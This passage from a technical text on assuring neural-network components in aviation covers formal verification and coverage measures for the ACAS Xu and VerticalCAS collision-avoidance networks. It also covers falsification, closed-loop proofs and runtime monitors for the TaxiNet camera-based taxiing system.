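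Combinatorial coverage and world-model coverage are both measured without examining the network. Two policies that go through the same tests get the same score, even if one also reacts dangerously to a road sign that nobody thought to include. In written code, that reaction might have been an unexecuted branch that an engineer would have had to explain.

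## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs and coverage of operating conditions

Networks that keep aircraft from colliding are about the easiest learned components to assure. They have three to seven inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed. They were trained on tables that give the preferred action in millions of situations, so testers can check the networks' outputs against the tables. They are small enough for software to prove properties of their behavior. Evidence that is hard to get for these networks will be even harder to get for a network that steers by camera images.

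### From a table to a network

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. In the newer ACAS X family, ACAS Xa also gives vertical advice, to large crewed aircraft, while ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. The five ACAS Xu advisories are clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees a second). The aircraft carrying the system is the ownship, and the other is the intruder. The system has to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the two come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

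Nobody wrote these advisories as rules. Engineers described encounters as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, the actions available, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out the calculation for VerticalCAS, an open-source example they based on an early ACAS Xa because parts of ACAS X were not public. Each pair of a state s and an advisory a gets a score Q:

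Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward and T is the probability of moving to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the max is the score of the best advisory in each one. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a near collision scores −1,000, any alert scores −10, and one second remains. If the system gives no alert, the chance of a near collision is 5%, which gives a score of −50. If it issues a climb alert, the chance falls to 1%, and the score is −10 for the alert plus −10 for the remaining risk, or −20. The climb alert scores higher, so the program uses −20 as the value of that state when it scores the states one second earlier. The program repeats this until the scores stop changing. For VerticalCAS, which has about 36 million states, that takes a few minutes.

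The resulting table of scores is hard to store on an aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full ACAS Xu table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping states where the scores change smoothly, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still needed over 2 GB. Older certified hardware could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 MB. For VerticalCAS, networks reduced the storage needed from 1.22 GB to 103 KB.

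The training had to preserve the ranking of the advisories, because a tiny error can change which of two closely scored advisories ranks first. Julian and colleagues therefore used a loss function that penalised errors more heavily if they could change the best advisory. In states that needed a turn advisory, the network gave the same one as the table 90% to 94% of the time with this loss, compared with 72% to 74% with an ordinary loss. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, apparently because it smooths over the jumps between the table's grid points.

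A network can perform much better on average over all states than in the dangerous ones. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the standard ACAS Xu networks with ACAS Xu tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between tables, since the networks learned from a table with 120 million states and the tables in this comparison have about 450 million in total.

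The same work weakens the case for using a network. A binary decision diagram stores a table as a series of yes/no questions and merges any branches that lead to the same answers. Boniol and colleagues used such diagrams to compress each 944 MB table to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory, and checked the resulting program against every entry. The diagrams make the learned component unnecessary for a single intruder, but they do not keep the scores that ACAS Xu needs to combine advice about several intruders.

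### Proving what a small network can output

A proof about a network covers every input in a stated range. For example, the two units in the earlier corridor network output max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the distances to the walls. Their sum should never exceed 5, but training left out this cap. If the robot works only where both distances are between 0 and 4 metres, the missing cap is harmless, because the sum equals the difference between the two distances and so cannot exceed 4.

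A verifier first calculates bounds. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so each unit outputs between 0 and 4, and their sum is between 0 and 8. Since 8 is more than 5, these bounds don't show whether the sum can exceed 5. The upper bound is loose because it allows both units to reach 4 at once, which cannot happen.

The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the first unit is on or off:

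- **On:** x₁ is greater than x₂, so the second unit is off and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 4.
- **Off:** x₁ is no greater than x₂, so the output is x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 4.

Every permitted input belongs to one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 4 and the requirement holds. If the distances can go up to 10 metres, the output in the first case reaches a maximum of 10 at the input (10, 0). The verifier then returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

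Splitting on every unit quickly becomes impossible, since 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers use bounds to show that most units are always on or always off in the range of interest.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Reluplex was the first tool to verify networks of a useful size. Earlier specialised tools had verified only networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a unit temporarily have an output that does not match its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits on the unit only after five repairs.

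Katz and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu that consisted of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. The table shows seven of the ten properties they checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
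| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second version) | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
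| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

They also proved the other three, each for one network, in 5.5 to 50 hours.

Of the two false properties, the last one in the table exposed a real mistake. For one input, the network's output differed from the table it was trained on, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures of the second property acceptable because the requirement they had written was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

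Boniol and colleagues later checked the ten properties on their tables, and four failed in at least one table. Some of the properties were meant for a single network and may not have been reasonable requirements for others. Even so, a network that copied these tables perfectly would violate properties that researchers have used for years as examples of safe behaviour. A verifier cannot determine whether the table or the property is right, so engineers would have to decide.

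### Solvers in 2026 and the rounding problem

Verification tools now compete every year on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams took part in July 2026. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, alongside much larger image classifiers. The time limits in one set of problems may total at most six hours, whereas Reluplex needed 110 hours for its first property alone. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

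The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. It bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines and propagates these bounds through the network on a graphics processor. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases on individual units. Bounding and splitting are the same two steps used in the corridor example, on a much larger scale.

Network size alone is a misleading measure of progress, because many of the verification problems concern local robustness. A proof of local robustness shows that the network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one input, such as a photograph. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such proofs sometimes covered networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but only for a tiny part of the possible inputs. The largest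 network for which they had proved a property over the full input range had 270 units.

A property proved of a network may not hold when the network runs on the aircraft, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Suppose one unit adds 16,777,216 to its input and the next subtracts the same number. In exact arithmetic, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216 and the output is 0. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic could correctly conclude that the output is at least 1 whenever the input is, but the running network would violate that property. Real networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but even a small rounding error can violate a property that was proved with a smaller margin.

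Verifiers also round their own calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

The problem also affected the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so the judges could count one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as both correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues used one fixed software version for checking, but concede that borderline cases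 could still come out differently on another system. A proof for an aircraft would therefore have to account for the arithmetic of its onboard processor.

### From one output to a whole flight

None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A network can satisfy "if the intruder is directly ahead, turn" for every input and still command the turn too late, or switch between left and right every second. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) separates proofs about the network alone from proofs about the network together with the physical system it controls. Proving safety in flight requires the second kind, because the network and the aircraft form a closed loop.

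Julian and Kochenderfer produced such a proof for VerticalCAS. They used nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, and assumed the intruder flies level. They divided the remaining inputs (the altitude difference, the ownship's climb rate and the time until horizontal separation is lost) into 653,600 cells. For each cell and network, a verifier found all the advisories the network could give anywhere in the cell. This took about 5.5 hours of processor time.

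The next step was to follow the aircraft through the cells. Let h be the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and u its acceleration, all in feet and seconds. One second later,

h′ = h − v − u/2

For example, if a cell covers h between 200 and 210 feet and v between 0 and 2 feet per second, and the network advises a descent, so that u is −12.2, then h′ is between 204.1 and 216.1 feet. The program marks every cell that overlaps this range as reachable. If a cell allows two advisories, the program follows both. It starts with all the cells 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, and at each step adds intruders that could appear from above or below.

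No reachable cell contained a near collision. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation, so the result holds for all later times. The result also covers every point in a cell, including points that no simulation included.

The proof depends on its assumptions about the pilot. After "clear of conflict", the original decision process allowed the pilot to accelerate up or down at up to 10.7 feet per second squared, but the proof assumed a limit of 8. The proof failed when this limit was raised to 9 and the limits for the other advisories were loosened correspondingly, although the cause may have been the coarse cells rather than a real danger. If the pilot responded three seconds late, near collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this by adding a rule outside the network that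 prevents a second reversal.

Turning is harder to analyse than climbing. Analysis of the horizontal system needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. The analysis could not prove safety with equal speeds or with position errors of 5%.

The original ACAS Xu networks did worse. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backwards from collisions to see whether any permitted starting position could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the system's advice and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. They usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

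Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, all 150 million encounters produced about seven. A developer who ran only one batch with different starting altitudes would most likely have seen none.

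They did prove safety for a limited case, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by rounding the network's inputs to a grid before each run. For example, they rounded speed to the nearest 50 feet per second. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so running it on each relevant one amounts to a proof. This works for a network of any size, but the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the guarantee applies only to the version with rounded inputs.

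Teuber and colleagues instead used other researchers' proof that a certain set of vertical manoeuvres is safe for unlimited time, so they only had to show that the network always selects from that set. They examined larger VerticalCAS networks, with six layers of 45 units, and again assumed that the intruder flies level. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and unsafe after each of the six stronger advisories. In one case, the system advised a climb and then a steep descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

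This does not contradict the 2019 proof, since the networks were different and the later analysis allowed more starting positions. Teuber and colleagues did not count "clear of conflict" as a possible cause of collisions, so even the two safe results are incomplete. They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range.

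All these proofs treat a collision as possible, however unlikely it is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead models aircraft movements as random to obtain probabilistic guarantees for VerticalCAS. This is closer to how the original tables weigh risk, but the guarantees are reliable only if the assumed probabilities are accurate.

### Counting the operating conditions

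Regulators also want to know whether the tests covered the conditions in which the system will operate, known as its operational design domain (ODD). In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", to the "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness. It does not specify what level is necessary or how to measure it. An earlier report by EASA and Collins Aerospace proposed dividing the ODD into parts and checking that each contains enough examples, but did not specify how large the parts should be.

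Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), turned this into a calculation for VerticalCAS. They divided each input into bins and counted a combination of bins as covered if at least one recorded situation fell within it. Their bins were:

| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's height relative to the ownship | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Ownship's climb rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
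| Intruder's climb rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 |

Multiplying the bin counts gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team then merged all nine previous advisories into one bin and did the same for the intruder's climb rate, which never changed in their simulations. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

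Next they removed combinations that they considered irrelevant to safety. The first rule is a bound on altitude. With a level intruder, the ownship can close a vertical gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a near collision requires the gap to be 100 feet or less. The largest gap that matters with t seconds left is therefore

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × t)

With ten seconds left, an intruder more than 633 feet above or below cannot become a threat. With about 26 seconds or more left, the bound covers the full 1,500 feet and excludes no intruders.

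The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, such as when the ownship is below the intruder and descending. Together, the two rules leave 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million rows of data from the team's earlier simulations covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%.

The low figure is unsurprising, because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. But it shows that the amount of test data is a poor measure of coverage. Before the two rules were applied, the data covered 6,455 combinations, with an average of about 300 rows in each. Most of the runs had repeated similar situations.

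Each missing combination is a situation that an engineer can test, as with the combinations that NIST counts. If the missing combination is an intruder 300 feet above and 12 seconds away while the ownship climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, an engineer can simulate that encounter and look up the expected advisory in the original table. Stefani and colleagues have a program that lists every missing combination, so a team can add tests until none is left.

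### Testing the study's choices

The percentage depends heavily on what the team merged and removed. They merged the previous advisories because this input exists to keep the advice consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. That is reasonable for measuring only which encounters have been simulated. But in Julian and Kochenderfer's version of VerticalCAS, the previous advisory determines which of nine networks runs, so a combination would count as covered for all nine after a test of only one.

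In the proofs by Teuber and colleagues, the networks were safe after two of the previous advisories and unsafe after six, so it matters whether the bins separate the previous advisories. If each of the nine advisories had its own bin, there would be 687,744 combinations after applying the two rules. The same data would cover between 0.3% and 2.62% of them, depending on how many previous advisories occurred in each situation.

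Merging the intruder's climb rate leaves out every encounter with a climbing or descending intruder. It also changes the altitude bound, because if both aircraft can move at 3,200 feet per minute, the gap can close twice as fast and the full altitude range becomes relevant with 13 seconds left instead of 26. Stefani and colleagues mention this adjustment but did not need it for their level intruders. Their data could cover at most about 0.1% of all 55,296,000 combinations.

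The altitude bound is sound under its assumptions, because it rests on how fast the aircraft can move. The rule about diverging aircraft is harder to defend, and it accounts for most of the reduction. Of the 192,000 combinations, 152,832 have bin centres within the altitude bound, so the bound removes only about a fifth. The rule about diverging aircraft then halves the remainder to 76,416.

A faulty network might endanger two aircraft that are moving apart, for example by advising a descending ownship to climb back towards the intruder. Bak and Tran found a horizontal version of this fault in ACAS Xu, which turned an aircraft back into a path it was already leaving. Under the DLR rule, a developer could reach 100% coverage without running any test that starts with the aircraft moving apart vertically. Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination,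 but this is true only if the network already gives sensible advice in the situations they removed.

The size of the bins is also a matter of judgement. The team made the altitude bins 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and used the same resolution across each range. Doubling the bin widths for altitude, climb rate and time would have reduced the 192,000 combinations to 24,000, and the same data would probably have scored much higher. Neuron coverage has a similar weakness because it depends on a chosen threshold, although a pilot can judge whether 30 feet is a sensible step.

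The main limit of Stefani and colleagues' measure, which they acknowledge, is that a covered bin shows only that someone tested the region, not that the network behaves correctly there. In Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, by contrast, the verifier has checked the network's advice at every point inside each cell. Stefani and colleagues also note that similar inputs can produce very different activity inside a network, so even full coverage of the operating conditions may exercise its internal behaviour unevenly.

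Each added variable multiplies the number of combinations by its number of bins. At one test a second, the 76,416 combinations would take 21 hours and the original 55,296,000 would take 640 days. One more variable with ten bins, such as the pilot's delay in responding, would increase the 640 days to more than 17 years. Stefani and colleagues suggest combining related variables and, if the certification authority agrees, leaving out very unlikely combinations. They have not yet tried either on a larger system. With ten bins each, n variables produce 10ⁿ combinations, so treating every pixel of a camera image as a variable is impractical.

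## Taxiing by camera: testing a vision network inside a control loop

Engineers can define the valid inputs of a collision-avoidance network, but not those of a network that takes in camera images. TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway, illustrates the problem. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, the DARPA programme where the term "learning-enabled component" originated.

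### One network and a handwritten controller

TaxiNet's network estimates two errors from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. The main requirement is that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*).

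Testers have a good oracle here, since a simulator always has the aircraft's true position. But, as in the braking example, the network's average error on a set of test images is a poor guide to where the aircraft will go. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (a different Katz from the one behind Reluplex), give the steering law for a similar system:

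steering angle = −0.74 × p − 0.44 × θ

Here p is the estimated cross-track error in metres and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. Suppose the network's position estimate is 2 metres too far to the right in every image. The aircraft stops turning only when the estimate reaches zero, so it settles 2 metres to the left of the centreline and breaks the requirement. If the error is instead 2 metres to the right in half the images and 2 metres to the left in the other half, at random, its average size is the same but the wrong commands largely cancel.

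### Why the set of valid images has no definition

To prove something about every valid input, an engineer first has to define which inputs are valid. For TaxiNet, Katz and colleagues write, that would mean defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". An image of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours consists of 216,000 numbers. The range of each number is easy to specify, but nearly every image within those ranges is coloured noise, so a proof over all of them would have to cover inputs that have no right answer.

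Counting bins has the same problem here as it did for the walking robot's states. Katz and colleagues used images of only 8 by 16 grey pixels. Even if each pixel is classed as just "dark" or "bright", there are 2¹²⁸ bins (about 3 × 10³⁸), and nobody knows how many of them images of a real runway could fall into. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) confirms that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically.

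Engineers can still list the conditions outside the aircraft, such as the time of day and the weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive the operating domain automatically from recorded conditions. They place a bell-shaped region around each recorded condition, and a new condition belongs to the domain if it is close enough to the recorded ones. But their method works on parameters such as altitude, not on pixels, and each combination of parameters can produce countless images. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of runway images, notes that earlier work on landing by camera rarely described its operating domain in detail.

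### Searching a simulator for failures

Fremont and colleagues used falsification, an automated search for conditions in which a system breaks a stated requirement. They ran TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane and varied the aircraft's starting position across and along the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The Berkeley researchers who ran the search did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not use that information to guide it.

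Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, the team relaxed the requirement so that it had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. Their software scored each run by how far it was from breaking the requirement, with a negative score if it broke it. Under the original requirement, a run that strays at most 1.2 metres scores 0.3 and one that strays 4 metres scores −2.5. Such scores can guide a search for failures, but TaxiNet failed so often that random sampling was enough. Of more than 4,000 random runs, 55.2% met the requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

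The team then plotted the scores against each variable. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses and hides the markings. TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons too, which was harder to explain because the view was bright. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

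Nobody had listed shadows as a variable. The search found them only because they depend on the time of day and the cloud, which were both on the list. The team had originally listed tyre marks too, but they made almost no difference. A coverage figure would again depend on bin size. With 500-metre bins, a test that started at 1,100 metres would have covered the bin containing most of the crossing.

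To find out which component was at fault, the team reran the failed cases, giving the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. None of them failed again, so the network was responsible. The team then retrained it in three ways.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original choice | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
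| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team took the network that had scored 82%, added images of the crossing to its training set and trained it further. Its score fell to 73% because it performed worse in other conditions. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

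*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a different kind of search, one for sequences of small pixel changes that steer the aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues object that this search finds only noise and misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

### A generative model in place of the camera

Falsification can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Katz and colleagues obtained a proof by replacing the camera with a second neural network, the generator from a generative adversarial network. In training, the generator learns to produce images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, until the two are hard to distinguish. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's cross-track error, its heading error, and two numbers that stand for everything else that varies, such as whether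 a dash of the centreline is in view.

They connected the generator's output to the controller's input, making a single network that takes four numbers and outputs a steering angle. Existing verification tools can handle this network. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles over all the images the generator could produce there. The team then followed the aircraft from cell to cell, as in the proofs for collision avoidance.

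The aircraft was certain to stay on the runway if it started anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If that error was below 10 degrees, the aircraft was near the centre within 16 seconds and remained there. These guarantees hold for every image the generator can produce and for a runway that extends 10 metres on each side of the centre. They are weaker than Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres.

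The guarantee depends on how well the generator reproduces what the camera would see. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore cannot rule out the failures that Fremont and colleagues found at the crossing and in afternoon shadow. Katz and colleagues also had to restrict the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, instead of −1 and 1, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits.

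To check the generator, they calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image it could produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from white to black. The measure showed that a competing generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. It is a kind of coverage measure for images, but it covers only the training set, so it cannot reveal conditions missing from those images.

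Later work has improved the proof methods more than the generator. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analysed two time steps together and proved safety in a case where step-by-step analysis failed after three seconds. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues used the combined generator and controller as one of the problems in their verification competition.

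### From an error rate to a probability of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates in a Markov chain, a model that steps from state to state with fixed probabilities. To build the table, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it mistook one position for another. They sorted cross-track error into five classes, from far left to far right, and heading into three: left, straight and right. The aircraft has left the taxiway when it is more than 8 metres from the centreline.

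The team gives its overall results only as graphs, but the published model is simple enough to work through by hand. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, the quickest way off the taxiway takes three wrong decisions.

| Decision | True state | Wrong action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centred, pointing straight | Turns right | 26.6% |
| 2 | Right of centre, pointing right | Goes straight | 19.9% |
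| 3 | Far right, pointing right | Goes straight | 17.2% |

The first figure is so high mainly because the network judges an aircraft that is pointing straight to be pointing left in 30.4% of images, and the controller then corrects an error that does not exist. In the second and third decisions the controller should turn left. It goes straight if the network reports that the aircraft is already centred and straight, or that it is right of centre but pointing left. The chance that all three mistakes happen in a row is

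0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.009

or about 0.9%. The matching route off the left side adds less than 0.01%, because the network is much better at recognising that the aircraft points left. A longer run gives the aircraft more chances to drift off.

The method works for a network of any size, and developers usually measure these error rates anyway. It also shows which errors matter. Misjudging a straight heading is common but does harm only after two more mistakes, while a mistake at the edge of the taxiway takes the aircraft off it immediately. But the analysis uses a crude model of the aircraft, and confidence intervals for the result took too long to compute beyond four steps.

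### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that each image is an independent draw, but a shadow or low sun lasts for many frames. If the conditions that cause the third mistake also always cause the first two, the probability of leaving the taxiway is 17.2%, about 19 times higher than the product. If the conditions behind the three mistakes never occur together, the probability is zero. Both cases fit the same table of error rates, because the table does not record which errors happen together.

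*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of light by splitting Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set. TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The paper built a separate error table for each set and used it to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray too far within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started centred and straight.

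| Light during the run | Probability of straying too far (worst case) |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

An analysis with a single error table would give the figure in the last row, which is fairly close to the average risk over many runs. TaxiNet's accuracy on the separate and combined images suggests that about 43% of the images were bright, and weighting the "bright throughout" and "dark throughout" results accordingly gives an average of roughly 33%. But a run in steady light has a risk of 3% if it is bright or 55% if it is dark, so the single figure would mislead an operator deciding whether to taxi at dusk.

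Watson and colleagues also give a rule for changing conditions. If the risk in each segment of a run is at most ε, whatever the light, the risk over k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This holds only if each segment leaves the aircraft in a state from which the bound applies again. With a risk of 1% per segment, the risk over 50 segments could be almost 40%. The rule covers bright and dark conditions in any order, but only conditions that somebody has identified and collected images of.

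### Monitors that reject doubtful images

A monitor can check each image during operation and reject those the network is likely to get wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues based theirs on rules about the activity of neurons in TaxiNet's later layers. When the activity matches a pattern that usually accompanies a large error, the system discards the image and takes another. About 82% of the images pass. With the error rates for those images, the probability of leaving the taxiway in the three-step example falls from 0.9% to 0.4%.

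If too many images in a row fail the check, the system stops. The published model allows ten attempts, and 17.9% of images fail. Assuming again that images fail independently, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this low probability as a sign that the fail-safe works well. But if glare makes one image fail, the next nine will probably contain the same glare, and the system will stop about as often as it encounters glare.

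In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) predict the size of the error in each image. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values nearby and becomes less certain as they get further away. They measure the distance between images using the features that the taxiing network extracts, condensed to fewer numbers. They gave the Gaussian process 600 images with known errors. For each new image, it returns the most likely error and a standard deviation.

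An engineer can use the predicted error and its standard deviation to calculate the probability that the true error is within a given limit. If the predicted error is 0.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the true error has a 99.5% chance of being within 1.5 metres. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the chance drops to 54%. Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement to apply, so they compared the predictions with the true errors. In familiar conditions, 68% of the true errors were within one standard deviation of the prediction, as expected. Only 91% were within two, which left 9% outside, nearly twice the expected 5%.

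The standard deviation generally rose in fog and at 6 pm, conditions that were missing from the training images, so it can also serve as an alarm. But because it is calculated from the network's features, it may miss an unusual image that the network processes much like an ordinary one. Asaadi and colleagues had not yet linked the predicted error to the probability that the aircraft exceeds its limit.

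### Conformal methods and their assumption

Conformal anomaly detection sets an alarm threshold without assuming a bell curve. Developers set aside some familiar images for calibration and give each a score for how unusual it is. For a new image they calculate

p = (number of calibration images at least as unusual + 1) / (number of calibration images + 1)

If four of 999 calibration images are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 raises an alarm. At this threshold, at most 1% of familiar images cause a false alarm. The rate of missed alarms has no such limit, because it depends on whether the score is high for the images that matter.

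*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) combines the p-values from a sequence of images. One version computes 0.5/√p for each image and multiplies the results. An image with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so three in a row multiply it by 125, while an ordinary image with p = 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. A lasting change therefore raises the product much more than a single odd frame does.

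The limit on false alarms holds only if the new and calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Successive frames from a moving aircraft break this assumption because each is nearly identical to the one before, so one slightly unusual stretch of runway can produce a long series of low values.

A related method, conformal prediction, makes the network output a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to a simulated taxiing task with 15 possible states. Scarbro and Mangal explain in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) that even changing the controller can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the set contains the true position 98% of the time near the centreline and 60% of the time near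 the edge. If 95% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, the average is 96%. A new controller that spends 30% of its time near the edge reduces the average to 87%, although neither the network nor the weather has changed. The average also doesn't show that the sets are least reliable near the edge, where the aircraft is in most danger.

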